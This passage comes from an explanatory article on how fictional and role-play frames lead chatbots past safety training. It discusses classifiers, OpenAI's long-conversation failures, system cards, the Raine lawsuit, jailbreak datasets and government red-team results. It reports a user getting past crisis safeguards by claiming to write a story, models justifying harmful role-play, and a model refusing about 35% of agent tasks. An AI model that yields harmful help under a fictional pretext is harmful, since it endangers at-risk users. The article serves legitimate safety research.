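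The effect of an inserted word also depends on when it appears. Inserting the usual reasoning word at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo's maths accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. A signal to think again may come too late once an answer is well under way. Zhang and colleagues' inserted tokens still worked after hundreds of words, perhaps because they begin a new reply instead of continuing the old one. However, those tests measured refusal in chat models, while the Olmo tests measured maths in a base model.

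Reasoning first also can't help much if it leads to the wrong decision. In the role-play tests, models often mentioned the harm in their reasoning and then justified staying in character. Written rules would have to specify what a fictional setting does and doesn't excuse, and the model would have to give those rules priority over the role.

### A judge that didn't write the answer

A separate classifier can review the exchange after the assistant has written some or all of its answer. The assistant's earlier words influence what it writes next, whereas the classifier only has to produce a verdict and has no opening of its own to stay consistent with. The classifier also has information that wasn't available when the assistant began. If a poem hides a harmful request, for example, the answer may state the poem's meaning plainly.

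But the classifier's input still includes the frame. If the classifier is a causal language model and the exchange appears in its normal order, it processes the story before the answer. It could then label the answer harmless because it belongs to a story, as the assistant might. Showing the classifier only the answer would remove the story's influence, but also information it may need. Without the prompt, for example, a list of addresses and times could be a delivery schedule or a record of someone's movements.

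The separate classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' comparison blocked more than 90% of the harmful answers, but the requests in those exchanges were plain and the text was openly harmful. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an earlier version of Llama Guard missed most of the persuasive requests that had led Qwen2 to give harmful help. The tests used different requests as well as different classifiers, so comparing them can't show how much the persuasive framing mattered or how much it would have helped the classifier to see an answer.

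A classifier that rarely flags one set of harmless prompts can flag another much more often. Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3% of the XSTest prompts but 13.2% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Separate classifiers also add delay, and if they wait for the complete answer, the user may already have read it. A separate classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer, while one that reuses the assistant's own hidden states took about 25. The faster method needs access to the model's internals, which many hosted services don't provide.

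Researchers could measure how much a judge depends on the frame by showing it the same answer with the full prompt, with the request but no story, and alone. They would need harmful and harmless versions of each exchange. If adding an irrelevant story made the judge approve more harmful answers without improving its verdicts on harmless ones, the story would be misleading the judge too.

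## Evidence from deployed systems

A researcher can show a judge the same answer with and without a story. In everyday use, each conversation happens once, and nobody sees the reply the same person would have received without the story. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave a harmful answer after someone offered a fictional purpose, but not that the fiction caused the answer, because the chatbot might also have answered the plain request.

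Developers could better identify the cause by replaying conversations that went wrong. They could remove the fictional purpose from one copy of a conversation, leave it in another, and generate the final reply many times from each. No developer seems to have published such a test.

### An early warning that fades

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may refer someone to a helpline when they first mention suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

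In OpenAI's example, the first reading is right but stops guiding the replies, whereas in the deer sentence a wrong first reading outlasts the evidence against it. The personas that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied faded in much the same way as the reading in OpenAI's example. A model that gave more weight to recent messages would drop a false frame sooner, but it might also lose track of an earlier warning.

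OpenAI described a chatbot's risk of failure per reply as rising with the length of the conversation, but gave no failure rates for different lengths. Even if that risk stayed constant, a longer conversation would give the chatbot more chances to fail.

Another example in the same statement comes closer to a misleading frame. A user who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might miss the danger or treat the message as playful, in which case the model itself would be supplying the harmless frame.

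### What OpenAI changed

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said it planned to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By October 2025, when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI was rerouting such conversations and had updated the default model. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5.

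OpenAI also built a set of long conversations in which its models were especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. It didn't specify whether this was the percentage of replies or of whole conversations. If it was replies, and failures are independent, a model that is 95% reliable would get through a conversation with 20 risky turns without a failure only 36% of the time. The company warned that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. In actual traffic, it estimated a 65% drop in responses about self-harm and suicide that didn't meet its standards, but it gave no starting rate.

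The next large update came with OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In tests of long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI again gave no absolute rates. The 50% could mean half as many unsafe responses, which puts no limit on the earlier rate of safe ones. If it means 1.5 times as many safe responses, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. That is far below the 95% from October, but the new tests may have been harder, and OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

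The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations for ChatGPT to use in later ones. In OpenAI's evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note can carry a warning into a later conversation, but an inaccurate note would frame that conversation misleadingly. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes. A better test of side effects would use harmless conversations that sound alarming, such as a novelist's questions about a character's death.

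### What system cards report

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it revised its multi-turn tests to keep up with changing attacks, and that the model's overall safety performance was comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Opus 5's overall performance as comparable to Opus 4.8's, with few refusals of harmless requests. These comparisons are of little use to a reader who doesn't know how often the older models failed.

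Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several turns. Developers therefore can't assume that a change in one score will appear in the other. The model also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Businesses that build on the model directly don't get that prompt automatically, so their users may see different behaviour.

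In the October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI uses a score called "not_unsafe", for which a language model checks that a response contains nothing that company policy disallows. A response that misunderstands the prompt can therefore count as safe, as in the tests with verse. In the August 2026 card for updated GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use because that setting covers the vast majority of usage. Most conversations may therefore not benefit from the improvements that researchers have found with high reasoning effort.

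Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports automated safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each company chooses its own test conversations, graders and baseline, so readers can't use these documents to rank the companies. Readers also can't tell why a conversation failed, because none of the published summaries separates cases where the model kept a false reading from cases where it read the situation correctly and helped anyway.

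### The Raine lawsuit

Court papers describe a case in which a user said he was writing fiction while the surrounding messages pointed to a real danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), citing The New York Times, reported that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested a helpline but he got past its safeguards by telling it he was writing a story.

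The family's lawyers set out the order of events in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that:

1. By 10 March, he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and it had described them as suicidal ideation.
2. By 21 March, he was asking for information about suicide. ChatGPT raised the possibility that he was asking for a piece of writing, and also offered support if his reasons were personal.
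3. When he asked a further question, it first gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was creating a character, and it then answered.
4. Early on 22 March, he told ChatGPT about a suicide attempt, and it responded to the attempt as real.

If this account is accurate, the case differs from the deer sentence because the evidence of danger came before the fictional purpose as well as after it. A model that kept its first reading would have continued to treat him as at risk, but one late remark apparently outweighed much of what he had already said. The fictional reading didn't last either, since ChatGPT didn't treat the reported attempt as part of a story.

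The family alleges that ChatGPT continued to give dangerous help anyway. That would best fit the third failure, in which the model reads the prompt correctly but responds wrongly. The lawyers go further and argue that when ChatGPT first mentioned writing, it understood he was probably asking for himself. The reply they quote leaves both possibilities open, so it is weak evidence of what the model had inferred.

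According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause the death of the teenager, Adam, and had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also said he had described risk factors that began several years before he used ChatGPT. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to blame everyone else, including Adam.

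OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint contained "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Selection affects both sides' evidence. More than 100 referrals to help don't rule out dangerous answers elsewhere in the same conversations, and alarming excerpts can't show how often such answers occurred.

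In the complaint, the lawyers also say that OpenAI loosened its instructions on self-harm in February 2025, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. But by their account, his crisis also deepened during those months. Without a similar user whose chatbot kept the old instructions, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the change in instructions and how much from the crisis.

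No court had settled these questions by late 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had brought a number of such cases into one proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December.

### How common role-play frames are

In 2023, Yi Liu and others sorted 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website and found some form of pretending in 76 of them. The same year, Xinyue Shen and others gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on forums, chat servers and websites, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Both collections include only prompts that people chose to share, and those prompts were aimed at models that developers have long since replaced.

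Role-play is rare in ordinary use. In 2025, Aaron Chatterji and others, including researchers at OpenAI, classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and put 0.4% of messages under games and role-play, with fiction writing counted separately. Anthropic found the same year that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations.

The contents of chat logs depend heavily on who supplies them. In 2024, Wenting Zhao and others published WildChat, a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. Automated classifiers flagged more than 10% of the users' messages as toxic, and some jailbreak prompts came from hundreds of users. Free access without an account probably attracted people who wanted to test the model's limits.

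Most role-play could be innocent even if nearly every jailbreak involved it. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt and every attempt uses role-play. If 0.4% of messages are role-play, then 40 of those 10,000 messages are role-play, and 39 of the 40 are harmless. This rate of attempts is invented, because developers don't generally publish one. Without the real rate, nobody can work out how strongly a fictional frame suggests a jailbreak attempt.

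Signs of danger are also rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 99% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.35 million people at the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026.

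Logs also rarely show whether a frame was misleading. They may record that a user claimed to be writing a novel, but rarely whether the novel exists. Researchers who label the claim false because the next request was alarming are assuming what they need to show. If they instead count only users who later admit to lying, they will miss nearly everyone else who lied.

### Government tests

Government testers know their own requests are harmful, which removes that uncertainty. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but doing so had become harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

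That is strong evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, though it covers one pair of models and a kind of misuse that developers give special attention. It doesn't show that the later model was better at abandoning a false reading, because extra filters could produce the same increase without changing how the model interprets a prompt.

Differences between developers were also large. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These rates are lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker could also try other techniques. Both reports predate the models of late 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems.

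### Which model wrote the reply

The model is only one part of a chatbot. OpenAI's classifiers can block a reply after the model has written it, so a user who sees a refusal can't tell whether the model detected the danger. The GPT-5.6 system card also describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations that no single moment would reveal. A model might therefore keep a misleading frame every time and still appear safe because another system intervened.

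Attribution is harder still when the model is replaced partway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers dealt with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers, so its results combined the two models. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. In a third test, which used long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the response, so a study of ordinary transcripts would have missed it.

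Safeguards outside the model, such as filters, routing and safety instructions, can hide both its improvements and its failures. If a filter blocks a misleading prompt before the model replies, nobody learns whether the model would have seen through it. To measure how well the model itself revises an early reading, a developer would have to run the same conversations without these safeguards, then add them back one at a time.

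Products also change while researchers study them. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that OpenAI responded to another family's case by saying the conversations took place with an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The safeguards may well be better now, but outside researchers can't rerun those conversations on the version that produced them. Only a developer that still has the old model, its instructions and its filters could test whether removing the frame would have changed the reply.
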